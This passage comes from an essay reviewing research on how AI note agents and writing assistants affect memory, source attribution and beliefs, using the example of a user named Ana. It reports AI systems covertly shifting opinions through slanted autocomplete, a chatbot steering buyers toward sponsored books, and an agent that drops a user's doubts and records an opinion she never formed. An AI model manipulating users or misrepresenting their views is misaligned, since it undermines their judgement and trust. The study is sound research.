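A directory also has to list what its owner knows without help, and people can get this part wrong too. Ward and Wegner describe an experiment in which people answered trivia questions either with Google or on their own, then rated themselves on statements such as "I am smart" and "I am good at remembering things". Those who had used Google rated themselves significantly higher.

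The Google users might simply have felt clever because they had got more answers right. So in a follow-up, the experimenters told people who had worked without Google that almost all their answers were correct. Both groups now believed they had done equally well, but the Google users still rated themselves higher. Ward and Wegner conclude that people had come to count the internet among their own mental tools. That goes somewhat beyond the ratings, which show that people felt better about their minds after searching but don't show where they thought each answer had come from.

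Elizabeth Marsh, a memory researcher at Duke University, has a less dramatic explanation. Search engines show a snippet of text under each link, and her experiments suggest that glimpsing a snippet makes a page feel familiar before anyone has read it. People then mistake this familiarity for knowledge. Her explanation fits notes quite well. Ana wrote the entries that her agent's page on trade draws on, so the page will feel familiar even if she could reproduce little of it. If she assumes she knows what it says, she has no reason to look it up before the council meeting. Whether she could still tell which sentences were hers depends on source memory (memory for where an idea or sentence came from).

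### What users say about their AI partner

Couples can compare their directories of who knows what. In Wegner's experiment, partners agreed about who knew more on 5.5 of seven topics, while strangers' guesses matched on only four. In *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) looked for something similar between people and generative AI by interviewing 14 knowledge workers, most of whom used AI daily or almost daily.

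The interviewees had a fair idea of what the AI was good for, but they didn't think it knew anything about their own expertise. It could pick this up if they supplied enough background, but only for that conversation. "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again," one said. They also found it passive. Colleagues came to them with questions because they knew who had the relevant expertise, whereas the AI only reacted to what it received. Several described themselves as the boss and the AI as an assistant or service provider.

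According to the theory, people should stop consulting a partner they don't believe, but the interviewees kept consulting the AI despite their doubts and checked its answers. Meske and colleagues suggest that the human directory needs "trust markers", labels that remind someone to verify what a particular source supplies. The interviewees placed these markers selectively, doubting facts and quotations the AI had introduced but generally trusting it to improve text whose content they had already vetted.

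This would not have helped Ana, although it seems sensible. Her agent summarized the Saturday market entirely from her own vetted words, but it left out the rain and gave her an opinion she had not yet formed. One interviewee with a background in psychology takes bullet-point notes during diagnostic conversations, sorts them, pastes them into ChatGPT and copies the result into reports. She rereads the result, partly for clumsy phrasing, and corrects mistakes. To notice that a doubt had been left out, she would have to compare the report with her bullet points or remember the doubt.

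The interviews averaged 29 minutes, and all the participants were regular users describing their own habits. Such interviews can show that one-sided partnerships of this kind exist, but not how common they are or whether people check as often as they say.

### Does a good partnership go with critical thinking?

Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, surveyed 645 college students in the United States and 246 in Türkiye to find out whether critical thinking depends on how someone divides work with an AI, and not just on how much they use it. The questionnaire covered signs of a transactive memory system, experience with generative AI, and confidence in working with it.

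Trust in the AI's credibility was almost unrelated to critical thinking (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Specialization and coordination, which the survey measured together, had the strongest correlation, at 0.17. Students who reported reworking the AI's suggestions and considering alternatives were also somewhat more likely to report critical thinking. In Akgun and Toker's statistical model, experience with AI was related to critical thinking only through these two habits. The model held in both the United States and Türkiye, with two exceptions. One was that the link between experience and a clear division of labour was stronger in the United States.

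A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the differences between students. Critical thinking was also measured with a single yes-or-no question, which asked whether the student had ever thought reflectively or critically while doing an academic task with AI. Akgun and Toker removed 26 students who could not back up their answer with any tactic, but a student can tick "cross-checked with other sources" on a list without having done it well, and students know which answer sounds better. Students who said that the AI's draft had shaped and limited their work were also more likely to say that they had transformed it. Akgun and Toker think that both answers reflect deep engagement with the draft, but the answers could equally come from students who tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire suggests.

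Confidence is hard to interpret for a different reason. In Lee's survey of knowledge workers, confidence in the AI was associated with less critical thinking, and confidence in oneself with more. Akgun and Toker combined both kinds of confidence, and confidence in judging the AI's output, into one score, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. And since they asked everything at one time, their survey can't show whether dividing the work well makes students more critical or critical students divide the work better. Its most useful result for Ana may be that it found no association between how much students trusted the agent and how closely they examined its output.

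### When the notes change and the directory doesn't

Wegner summed up the appeal of transactive memory in Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*: "You just have to remember who knows it." That is enough as long as the source still has the information. A paper notebook meets this condition almost perfectly, because the page stays the same even if Ana forgets what she wrote. Luhmann's card index was just as stable, since slip 57/12a kept its number and place no matter how many slips he added behind it.

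A spouse is less reliable, because people forget and unintentionally alter what they remember. But a husband who is unsure when the party starts will often say so, and if he gets it wrong, the couple finds out when they arrive. His wife can then correct her directory of what he reliably remembers, and next time she writes the time down herself.

A note agent can change far more than a spouse forgets, and with less warning. Karpathy's agent may revise many pages when its user adds a single source. Suppose the page on trade recorded that the bakery sold less on market day and that nobody knew whether the closure or the rain was to blame. Ana read it in the second week, and her directory has since held the entry "bakery question still open, details in the notes". In the fifth week the agent adds the traffic survey and rewrites the page to attribute the fall in sales to lost car customers. Her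 entry is now out of date, and she has had no sign of it. If she asks about the bakery, she gets a fluent answer with a citation.

Wegner and colleagues describe how, when couples change who is responsible for what, each partner can fail to store something because they expect the other to have it. The detail about the rain could be lost in the same way. Ana stopped trying to remember it because it was in her notes, and the agent left it out of its page. She can recover it only if the original entry still exists and she remembers that there was something to look for.

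Search replaces the part of the directory that records where notes are. Ana doesn't need to know that the agent moved her father's walk into the Trade folder, because she can search for "Dad". Reorganising notes therefore does less damage than it would in a filing cabinet, though it may still do some. Wegner and colleagues note that people who have to adopt a new way of organising information commonly have trouble retrieving what they had organised in the old way. But search only helps if Ana thinks to use it, and for that she has to know that the note exists and suspect that the current page differs from it.

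So Ana can forget where things are, but she must remember what sort of things she has written and know whether the page in front of her is her own text or a reworked version. She also needs to know whether the page has changed since she last relied on it, and on what kinds of question the agent has failed her before. That is still much less than the notes contain. Karpathy's design helps by leaving the raw sources untouched, so a directory entry that points to them stays correct. It also keeps a log of what the agent has done and when. But someone who adopted the system to escape bookkeeping is unlikely to read a log of every revision, and even if Ana read that the trade page changed on Tuesday, she wouldn't learn that a question mark had disappeared from it. It would help more if the agent told her when a revision had closed a question she had left open.

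### Agents with a lasting memory

Meske and colleagues interviewed people whose AI forgot them between conversations, but some current agents keep information between sessions. Notion's agent builds up memories of its user's role and priorities, and a wiki like Karpathy's carries everything over from one session to the next. Agents can also take the initiative, as Ana's did when it suggested closing the street only at weekends. Meske and colleagues recommended such features, including lasting recognition of the user's expertise and a way to make the AI less passive. The interviewees' complaints that the AI started from nothing each time and waited for instructions therefore apply to a generation of chat products, and need not apply to AI in general.

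The mixed trust is harder to remove. A lasting memory doesn't make an agent's claims about traffic any truer, and if the Santa Cruz result carries over, months of successful retrieval will lead people to remember less themselves. After seeing a hundred correct dates and figures, Ana could conclude that the store works and then trust a summary of her doubts for the same reason.

Lasting memory also creates a second directory, the agent's record of Ana, which can be wrong as well. A chatbot that forgot everything kept no such record, but an agent that saved "Ana supports the closure" in the first week might still be using it in the tenth. Software that files notes by a description of its user's persona starts from something much like a stereotype of a stranger, which people can replace as they get to know each other. Couples correct such mistakes in conversation, when one of them says "I haven't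 liked olives for years". Ana can correct her agent only if she can see what it has stored about her and thinks to look.

An agent can also have a record of someone's job and preferences without knowing what they know. One interviewee valued colleagues because they came to him when he was the one with the relevant expertise. To consult Ana in the same way, the agent would need a record that she was in the street that Saturday and it was not. It could then ask her whether the rain might explain the bakery's bad day, instead of writing that the bakery had lost its drivers.

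## Can people tell which parts of their notes came from them?

A note agent can log who wrote every line of a page, but Ana doesn't remember who wrote each one. Suppose that in the tenth week she rereads her page on trade and finds the sentence "Drivers from the villages stay away on closure days". The agent generalized this from a remark by Rosa, a baker, that her regulars drive in, but it sounds like something Ana noticed in the street. If Ana takes the sentence for her own observation, she will think that she and Rosa each noticed the same thing, when her only evidence is Rosa's remark.

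### How people work out where a memory came from

Source monitoring is the process of judging where a memory came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the standard account in *Source Monitoring*, and Johnson and Mitchell explain it in an encyclopedia article with the same title. A memory usually has no label marking it as read, heard or imagined, so people infer its source from what it contains and from what they expect each kind of memory to be like. Memories of things they saw or heard tend to include more detail about sights, sounds, places and times than memories of things they imagined, which tend to include more traces of the mental work involved. Ana will conclude that Rosa told her something if she remembers Rosa's voice and the queue at the counter, and that a thought was her own if she remembers struggling to put it into words.

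People usually judge where a memory came from quickly and without deliberation. When a mistake would have serious consequences, they check more slowly and may look for other facts that bear on the memory. Someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, for example, may reject that memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that day. Johnson and Mitchell report that errors are more common when the possible sources are similar, and when people are distracted or in a hurry.

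An agent's text can closely resemble its user's own notes. Ana's agent writes about the same street as she does, reuses many of her words, and shows its text on the same screen. What she saw and heard will not help her much to tell the two apart, so she has to rely mainly on whether she remembers doing the thinking.

People also confuse what they heard with what they inferred from it. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, they often remember hearing that he broke it. Ana's agent made a similar inference when it blamed the bakery's lower sales on lost car customers. After reading the agent's version a few times, Ana could easily misremember Rosa as blaming the closure outright.

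### Claiming other people's ideas

Unconscious plagiarism, also called cryptomnesia, is mistaking someone else's idea for one's own. Brown and Murphy began the experimental work on it in 1989, using a method described in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012). A group takes turns suggesting answers to a problem. Later, each member tries to write down only the answers they gave themselves, and then tries to think of new ones that nobody has given. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that Brown and Murphy's participants claimed other people's ideas in 3 to 9% of cases. They did so more often when writing than when speaking, according to a book by Kellogg quoted in The Marginalian (2014).

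People can also mistake a computer's contributions for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, then tried to recall the words they had found themselves. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had, but the task was different as well as the partner.

People also credit their own ideas to others, so vanity may not explain why they claim other people's. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* that Brown and Murphy's method could detect only stolen ideas, because nobody had to recall what the others had said. When Hollins and colleagues asked pairs of people to recall both their own ideas and their partner's, participants put their own ideas on their partner's list more often than they put their partner's ideas on their own. They also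 note that Brown and Murphy required people to list as many ideas as they had originally given. Some participants may have knowingly written down other people's ideas to fill the space.

People are much more likely to mistake someone else's idea for their own after they have worked on it. Stark, Perfect and Newstead first showed this in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, and Perfect and Stark's two experiments from 2012 follow the same pattern. In the first, groups of four students thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each student then wrote down three improvements to some of the group's ideas and pictured some of the others. A week later, they tried to list the ideas they had originally suggested. Among the ideas they had done nothing more with, 16% of those they listed had come from someone else, compared with about 36% among the ideas they had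 improved. In the second experiment, where students suggested improvements to things like their course and the city centre, the figures were 27% and about 41%. Picturing an idea did not increase the errors in either experiment. Fewer than 30 students completed each one, but several earlier studies had found the same effect.

Perfect and Stark's group tested several explanations for this. They tested whether people claim improved ideas because those ideas are richer in detail. When people pictured ideas that somebody else had already improved, they claimed no more of them than usual. The group also tested whether people claim the best ideas, and found that telling participants that judges had rated an idea highly did not change how often they later listed it as theirs. The 2012 experiments tested whether people claim ideas they have adapted to their own lives. Students who improved an idea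 for someone over 65 claimed it as often as those who improved it for themselves.

Perfect and Stark therefore think people mistake others' ideas for their own because of the mental work of improving them. In their view, improving an idea takes much the same work as having one, and people treat their memory of that work as a sign that the idea was theirs. People still made this mistake when offered money to avoid it, and they made it more often after a longer delay. When they had improved ideas on two occasions, they claimed up to 13 times as many as when they had not improved them, though they claimed few in the latter case.

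Ana did this kind of work for a fortnight after her agent asked about closing the street only at weekends. She wrote about which weekends, what the delivery vans would do and whether Rosa's regulars would come on a Friday. She clearly remembers thinking hard about the weekend plan, but only faintly remembers the question that started it. By the time of the council meeting, she may sincerely say she came up with the plan. Much of it is hers by then, but she will be wrong about what turned her thinking towards weekends, so she won't think to ask what other options the agent might have raised.

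### Ideas from a chatbot, a week later

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested source memory with a modern chatbot in *The AI Memory Gap*. They recruited 184 adults in Britain and the United States, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans or how a family doctor could help older patients remember their medicine. They gave five ideas of one to three words for each problem, and later added a sentence about each idea. They took their ideas from a chatbot for half of the problems and thought of their own for the other half. They also alternated between writing the sentences themselves and taking them from the chatbot, so every participant had ideas of their own that the AI had written up, AI ideas that they had written up, and ideas where either they or the AI had done both.

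About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. The screen showed the problem and the sentence but not the original idea. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

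| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Named the idea's source correctly | Named the sentence's source correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report the effect in odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Compared with doing everything themselves, people's odds of naming an idea's source correctly were 95% lower when the AI had the idea and they wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when they had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence. The fall in accuracy is smaller than the fall in odds. When participants did everything themselves, they were right 92.4% of the time, which is odds of about 12 to 1. Lowering those odds by 95% leaves about 0.6 to 1, or 38% accuracy. Lowering them by 86% would leave about 1.7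 to 1, or about 63% accuracy.

Participants claimed about 62% of the AI ideas they had written up themselves as their own, so they did worse than if they had guessed between the two possible answers, which would have made them right 50% of the time. Perfect and Stark's account predicts this, because writing a sentence about an idea is a way of working on it.

The errors in the reverse case suggest a second explanation. When the AI had written up a participant's idea, the participant credited the AI with the idea 36% of the time. In both cases, people may have judged the idea by the sentence, which was all they could see, and assumed that whoever wrote it also had the idea. Their answers to the two questions about an item were also so strongly correlated that the researchers could not fit a single statistical model to both.

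Zindulka and colleagues argue that people remember sources better when one party does the whole task, and they advise users who rely on memory to work either entirely alone or entirely with AI. But people who assume that whoever wrote the text also had the idea will be right whenever one party did both, even if they remember nothing. Some of the recovery to 79% in the last row of the table could therefore come from correct guesses rather than better memory.

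Zindulka and colleagues used a model to try to separate memory from guessing. It estimates that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When they had to guess, they tended to credit themselves for ideas and the AI for sentences. The researchers suggest that an idea remembered without detail feels like one's own thought, while a fluent, finished sentence seems more like a chatbot's.

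Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. Their average confidence about an idea's source was 85 out of 100 when they had done everything themselves and 80 when they had written up an AI idea, but their accuracy was 55 points lower in the second case. In that case, their confidence in a particular answer was practically unrelated to whether it was right. At the end, they also overestimated their overall accuracy, proportionally by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, so someone who had got 60% of the ideas right would typically have guessed about 67%. That overestimate is modest, and smaller than one might expect after Ward's finding that people rate their own memory higher when they have just used Google. The more serious problem for Ana is that feeling sure about where a particular idea came from would give her almost no help in judging whether she was right.

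People also said they remembered working on sentences they had never seen. They did so for 39% of new sentences about one of their own eight problems, compared with 18% of those about unfamiliar problems. This happened even though the researchers had put invented names in the sentences on familiar problems to make them distinctive, such as an "AquaClean" kelp bred to collect plastic. If Ana's agent adds a plausible sentence about trade, she may well think she worked on it because she has worked on so much like it.

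Ana should do better than these participants in some respects. They produced 40 ideas in a little over an hour, on problems somebody else had chosen. She collected her observations over three months, and many of them involve a particular place and person. Several participants reported that the source was easier to remember on topics they knew well. In other respects, she would probably do worse. More than half of the participants said that features of the writing, such as tone, length or British spelling, could help them spot the AI's sentences. An agent that has read forty of Ana's entries can write in something like her style and remove that clue. Zindulka and colleagues also expect summaries and paraphrases to make the sources even harder to tell apart, since they build directly on earlier text, but they have not tested this.

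### A word added to people's own lists

Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) tested whether people notice a change to something they have stored. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* describes three experiments in which University of Waterloo students heard about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a computer file. The screen then went dark while the students counted backwards in sevens for half a minute. In the first experiment, when the file came back, they copied the words onto paper and rated from 0 to 100% how confident they were that they had heard each one. The file was unchanged for the first three rounds, but in the fourth a researcher secretly added a word while the screen was off.

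All 72 students in the first experiment copied the added word, but 19 of them gave it a confidence rating of 0%. These students may have assumed the word was on the list because it was in the file, even though they didn't remember it, or they may have thought they were supposed to copy whatever was there. Copying the word is therefore weak evidence that someone believed they had heard it.

On the other measures, students were poor at detecting the added word, though they did better when it came first in the list. When the researchers put it in the middle, students' average confidence that they had heard it was 79%, not far below the 89% for real words. When it came first, their confidence was only 46%, and 17 of the 19 ratings of zero came from this group. The researchers then told everyone that they might have added a word and asked which one it was. Of the students with the word at the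 top, 53% picked it out, compared with 28% of those with it in the middle and about 5% expected from guessing.

The third experiment, with 120 students, avoided the ambiguity of copying. Students saw each word with the file still available and said whether they had heard it. They said they had heard the added word 78% of the time, usually choosing "definitely", and real words 98% of the time. This time the word's position made no clear difference. At the end of the experiment, 27% of the students identified a word added at the top and 18% identified one in the middle, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The advantage of the first position may be small or may depend on the details of the task.

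In the second experiment, the researchers took the file away and gave 40 students a surprise test. Students accepted the added word as part of the last list 60% of the time, compared with 66% for real words from that list and 2.5% for new words. The effect was weaker in the third experiment, where students accepted the added word a little under half the time, real words 70% of the time, and new words 4% of the time.

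What Risko and colleagues describe as a false memory was partly accurate. The students had seen the added word in the file and copied it onto paper a few minutes earlier, so they were right to find it familiar. They made a source error by thinking they had heard it in the original list. The 2.5% for new words is a slightly unfair comparison, because the students had never encountered those words. A better comparison is with words from the previous list, which students had heard and typed. They wrongly placed these on the last list 40% of the time. The difference between 60% and 40% was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

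The students responded somewhat differently to the added word, though they rarely said that their file had changed. They were less confident about it than about real words, and in the third experiment those who accepted the added word in the middle of the list took about 1.6 seconds to do so, compared with 1.1 seconds for a real word.

### Defending answers one never gave

People can fail to notice when someone changes their recorded opinions, even though these mean more to them than a list of unrelated words. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested for it in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* with a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. They used a magic trick to reverse some of the answers on the page, then asked participants to explain their views. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one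 of two. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had stated moments before.

The same group used this method again during a close Swedish election (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). They altered people's answers on the issues that divided the two coalitions, so that each person appeared to support the opposite coalition. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

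*Depolarizing American voters* offers an explanation that fits the source-monitoring account quite well. People may not have direct access to a stored attitude, so they infer what they think from the evidence. Their own completed survey is good evidence, because they are unlikely to have made several large mistakes on a simple form. Participants corrected only 12% of the altered answers in the paper's experiment with the magic trick, compared with 41% in its other experiment, which used a computer instead. The researchers suggest that people suspected the computer because they know that computers malfunction, whereas nobody expects ink to change. This explanation remains a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether people explained their answers aloud or in writing.

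Participants who argued for an altered answer may not have come to believe it. They could have been improvising to avoid looking foolish in front of a researcher. In an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people's voting intentions did not change. But 60% of the participants who noticed neither of two altered answers were less confident about those answers than about two unaltered ones.

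Other experiments did find that views changed. *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes* (Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) reported that people's political attitudes shifted towards the altered answers and that the shift lasted at least a week. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for the altered answer. Its persistence makes mere politeness a less likely explanation, since nobody has to keep up an improvised answer for a week.

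Memory for facts can change in the same way. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 volunteers watched a four-minute film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The researchers secretly altered some of the answers and discussed them with the volunteers. On a second questionnaire, most of the volunteers who had missed the changes revised their account of the film to match the altered answers.

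### When the agent rewrites notes openly

All of these researchers secretly altered people's words, and the participants had no reason to expect it. Ana uses her agent to edit her notes, so she should be more suspicious than someone holding a paper survey. The people who corrected 41% of their altered answers may also have been more suspicious.

But someone can know that a page has changed without knowing which part changed. The last question in Risko's experiments comes closest to Ana's situation, because by then the students had been told that the researchers might have added a word to their list. Most students still couldn't find it, although the list had only about 20 words and they had typed it minutes before. Ana would be looking through a page that draws on forty entries, some of them ten weeks old. Risko and colleagues expect people to do worse after days or months, though they have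 not tested such delays.

Real notes have an advantage over word lists because they mean something to their owner. A word added to a list of unrelated words contradicts nothing, but if the agent wrote that Ana's father walks easily from the car park, she would know at once that it was false. She is likely to miss changes that fit what she knows, such as a firmer version of a doubt. This advantage may be limited, though, because people in the survey experiments missed changes that reversed the meaning of their answers.

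The line "Ana supports the closure" works much like an altered answer. It is in her own notes and attributes an opinion to her, so if she doesn't remember having one that week, she may conclude that she must have. Her view was also unsettled, so she had no firm opinion to compare it with. She is safer than someone whose answer was altered, because the sentence is in the agent's words and in the third person, which gives her less reason to think "I wrote this", and because she can still read her original entry. She would be most at risk if she used the summary to draft a speech in favour of closure. She would then be arguing for a position that her notes had attributed to her, and Strandberg and colleagues found the largest shifts among people who had done that.

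None of these experiments tests omission, which was the first change in Ana's summary. Risko's students could see an extra word and ask themselves whether they remembered hearing it, but when a word is missing, readers have nothing in front of them to question. People are probably even worse at noticing omissions, but this is an inference from how source monitoring works and needs its own experiment.

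A merged sentence may also have no single source. Suppose the agent reads Ana's "Closure, or the rain??" together with the traffic survey and writes "Weather may have affected sales on the day and should be controlled for." The doubt is Ana's, the wording is the agent's, and the idea of controlling for weather may have come from the survey. Zindulka's participants found it easier to trace wording than ideas, and they often credited the AI with their own ideas when it had written them up. Ana could likewise take this sentence for routine caution from the agent and skip it, although she had stood in the rain herself. Marking the sentence as written by the agent would be accurate but could make that mistake more likely.

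## Does writing with an AI system change what people believe?

When Ana's agent completed her sentence with "the loss of passing trade for small shops", it gave her an argument against the closure. Writing it down may have made her more doubtful about the closure, whether or not she later remembers who supplied the words. Experimenters have looked for this effect by giving people writing tools that favour one side of a public question and then asking for their views on it.

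Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first test in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for or against it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who used the assistant were twice as likely as those writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with it. Some agreement was to be expected, since the assistant had written some of the words. But in a survey afterwards, without its suggestions, they were also significantly more likely to say they held its opinion.

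### Autocomplete that takes sides

Several of the same researchers ran two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people in total, registering their analysis plans in advance. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) report in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position in both experiments.

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, all favouring tests, and could accept one by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without its help. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on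 other topics to disguise the purpose of the study.

On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. That is as if nearly half of them had moved one step, for example from neutral to mildly in favour. The suggestions had more effect than the list. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions.

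People who reject every suggestion may differ from other writers to begin with, so any difference between them and the group that wrote alone may not be due to the suggestions. The second experiment accounted for such differences by measuring people's opinions weeks before they wrote. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, votes for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. People who saw them moved from their earlier position towards the one the suggestions favoured, while people who wrote alone did not change their position.

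Most people who saw slanted suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied outright that it had influenced their thinking. So if Ana felt sure that her agent had only saved her some typing, her certainty would be poor evidence that this was true.

### What happens at the pause

People often stop typing to work out what to say next, and autocomplete fills that pause. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects writing. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then played each session back to the writer and asked what they had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

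The assistant made a suggestion whenever the writer stopped typing for about two seconds. Several writers said they had been forming a sentence when a suggestion appeared, and had stopped to read it. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. Bhat and colleagues conclude that writers stopped asking what they thought about the subject and instead asked whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is much easier. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another read each suggestion in full at first but, after about four sentences, was pressing tab to accept them before reading to the end.

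These writers felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked, but they had no control over which ideas the assistant suggested. Even a writer who rejected a suggestion might spend the next few lines arguing against it, and so write about a topic the assistant had chosen.

The logs show the same pattern on a larger scale. People who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, had about four times the odds of writing about it. In the words they typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Part of this association must run the other way, because an assistant that continues people's text will suggest something about loneliness after they mention it. Comparing the groups avoids most of that problem because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant saw many suggestions about addiction and bullying, and they devoted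 more of their essays to those topics than people who wrote alone did.

The writers also gained little time for other thinking. On average, they took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent a lot of time reading suggestions.

### Why would writing change a belief?

Williams-Ceci told PsyPost, which published Dolan's article, that the experiments were not designed to find out which mental process shifts people's attitudes. The results fit some possible explanations better than others.

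One possible explanation is that suggestions make the arguments for one side easier to think of. A person who has just read several points in favour of testing will have them in mind when answering the survey, and will have fewer points against it. Psychologists call this biased scanning. If it is the cause, people need only read the suggestions to be influenced, which would explain why those who accepted none still shifted. A list of the same arguments should also work about as well, but it had less effect. That counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but not decisively, because people read the list once, before they began, while the suggestions kept appearing when they were looking for something to say.

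In the self-persuasion account, writing plays a larger role because people are more convinced by arguments they produce or develop themselves than by arguments they are given. This would explain why autocomplete had more effect than the list, and it fits Strandberg's finding that altered survey answers shifted people's attitudes most when people had argued for those answers. The account could also apply to the people who accepted no suggestions. They put none of the AI's words in their essays, but they may have written about its topics in their own words, as many people in Bhat's logs did, and persuaded themselves that way.

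*Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason for doubt. It compared four kinds of persuasive AI, including some that had people think the issue through in conversation. All four changed attitudes, but the conversations changed them little more than a single generic message did. If working with arguments were enough to make them more convincing, the conversations should have had a clear advantage. However, answering a chatbot may differ from writing one's own essay, because the chatbot is still making its case.

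Two older theories say that people bring their attitudes into line with what they have written. According to self-perception theory, they read their own essay as evidence of what they think, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments seem to have read their altered surveys. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when they have written something they don't believe, and they can relieve the discomfort by coming to believe it. Both theories predict that writers who learn the assistant was slanted should shift their attitudes less, because they have a reason not to treat the essay as evidence of their own views and an excuse for having written it. But telling people about the slant made no difference. Dissonance theory has another problem, because Bhat's interviewees mostly accepted sentences they agreed with, or at least did not dispute, and so had little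 to feel uncomfortable about.

People may also mistake the AI's arguments for their own, but that would more plausibly explain a belief that lasts for weeks than a shift minutes after the suggestions appeared. The most likely explanation seems to be a mix of the first two, in which the suggestions bring one side's arguments to mind and people then develop them in their own words. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to show people the same suggestions at the same pauses and let only half of them write about the suggestions.

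### Warnings

In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others right after. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," senior researcher Mor Naaman said, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The experiment divided 1,097 people among four topics and several conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

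Warnings do seem to work when the AI argues openly in a conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short notice explaining that such systems can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue gave no further protection.

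The difference may depend on who appears to be making the argument. A person who has read the notice can treat a chatbot's claims as the other side's case and discount them. Someone writing an essay has no visible opponent, and a suggestion they have accepted and reworded looks like part of their own case. The timing of the measurements may also have contributed. Orchinik and Rand's participants rated the same question just before and just after the conversation, so anyone who had read the notice and wanted to seem hard to fool could repeat their first answer. In the autocomplete experiment, people had given their first answer weeks earlier, so repeating it would have been harder.

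Telling people about an AI's influence afterwards has had little effect in other settings too. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations (2026)* describes a shopping experiment in which people chose a book, in some conditions with a chatbot that steered them towards sponsored titles. They could keep the book or take a dollar instead. When the researchers revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting and offered the choice again, the share of people keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points. Many may have kept the book because they liked it, so this doesn't show that the chatbot had given them a preference that persisted after the disclosure.

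Labels that only identify the author may not make a message less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert, even though most people believed the label. Granola's grey text is this kind of label. It would show Ana that the AI had written a sentence about trade, but she might find the sentence just as convincing. Orchinik and Rand's notice was more useful because it gave people a reason to suspect that the AI had left things out.

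Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work if it appeared next to each slanted suggestion as the person wrote. An ordinary note agent could not give such warnings reliably, because it would first have to detect which of its suggestions were slanted.

### Taking the AI's answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people for cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with barely any checking. They used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

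In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Without telling them, the researchers had set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with equal confidence. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Access to it raised that figure to 71.0% when the chatbot was correct and lowered it to 31.5% when it was wrong. People with access consulted it on only a little over half of the puzzles, so its effect on those must have been larger.

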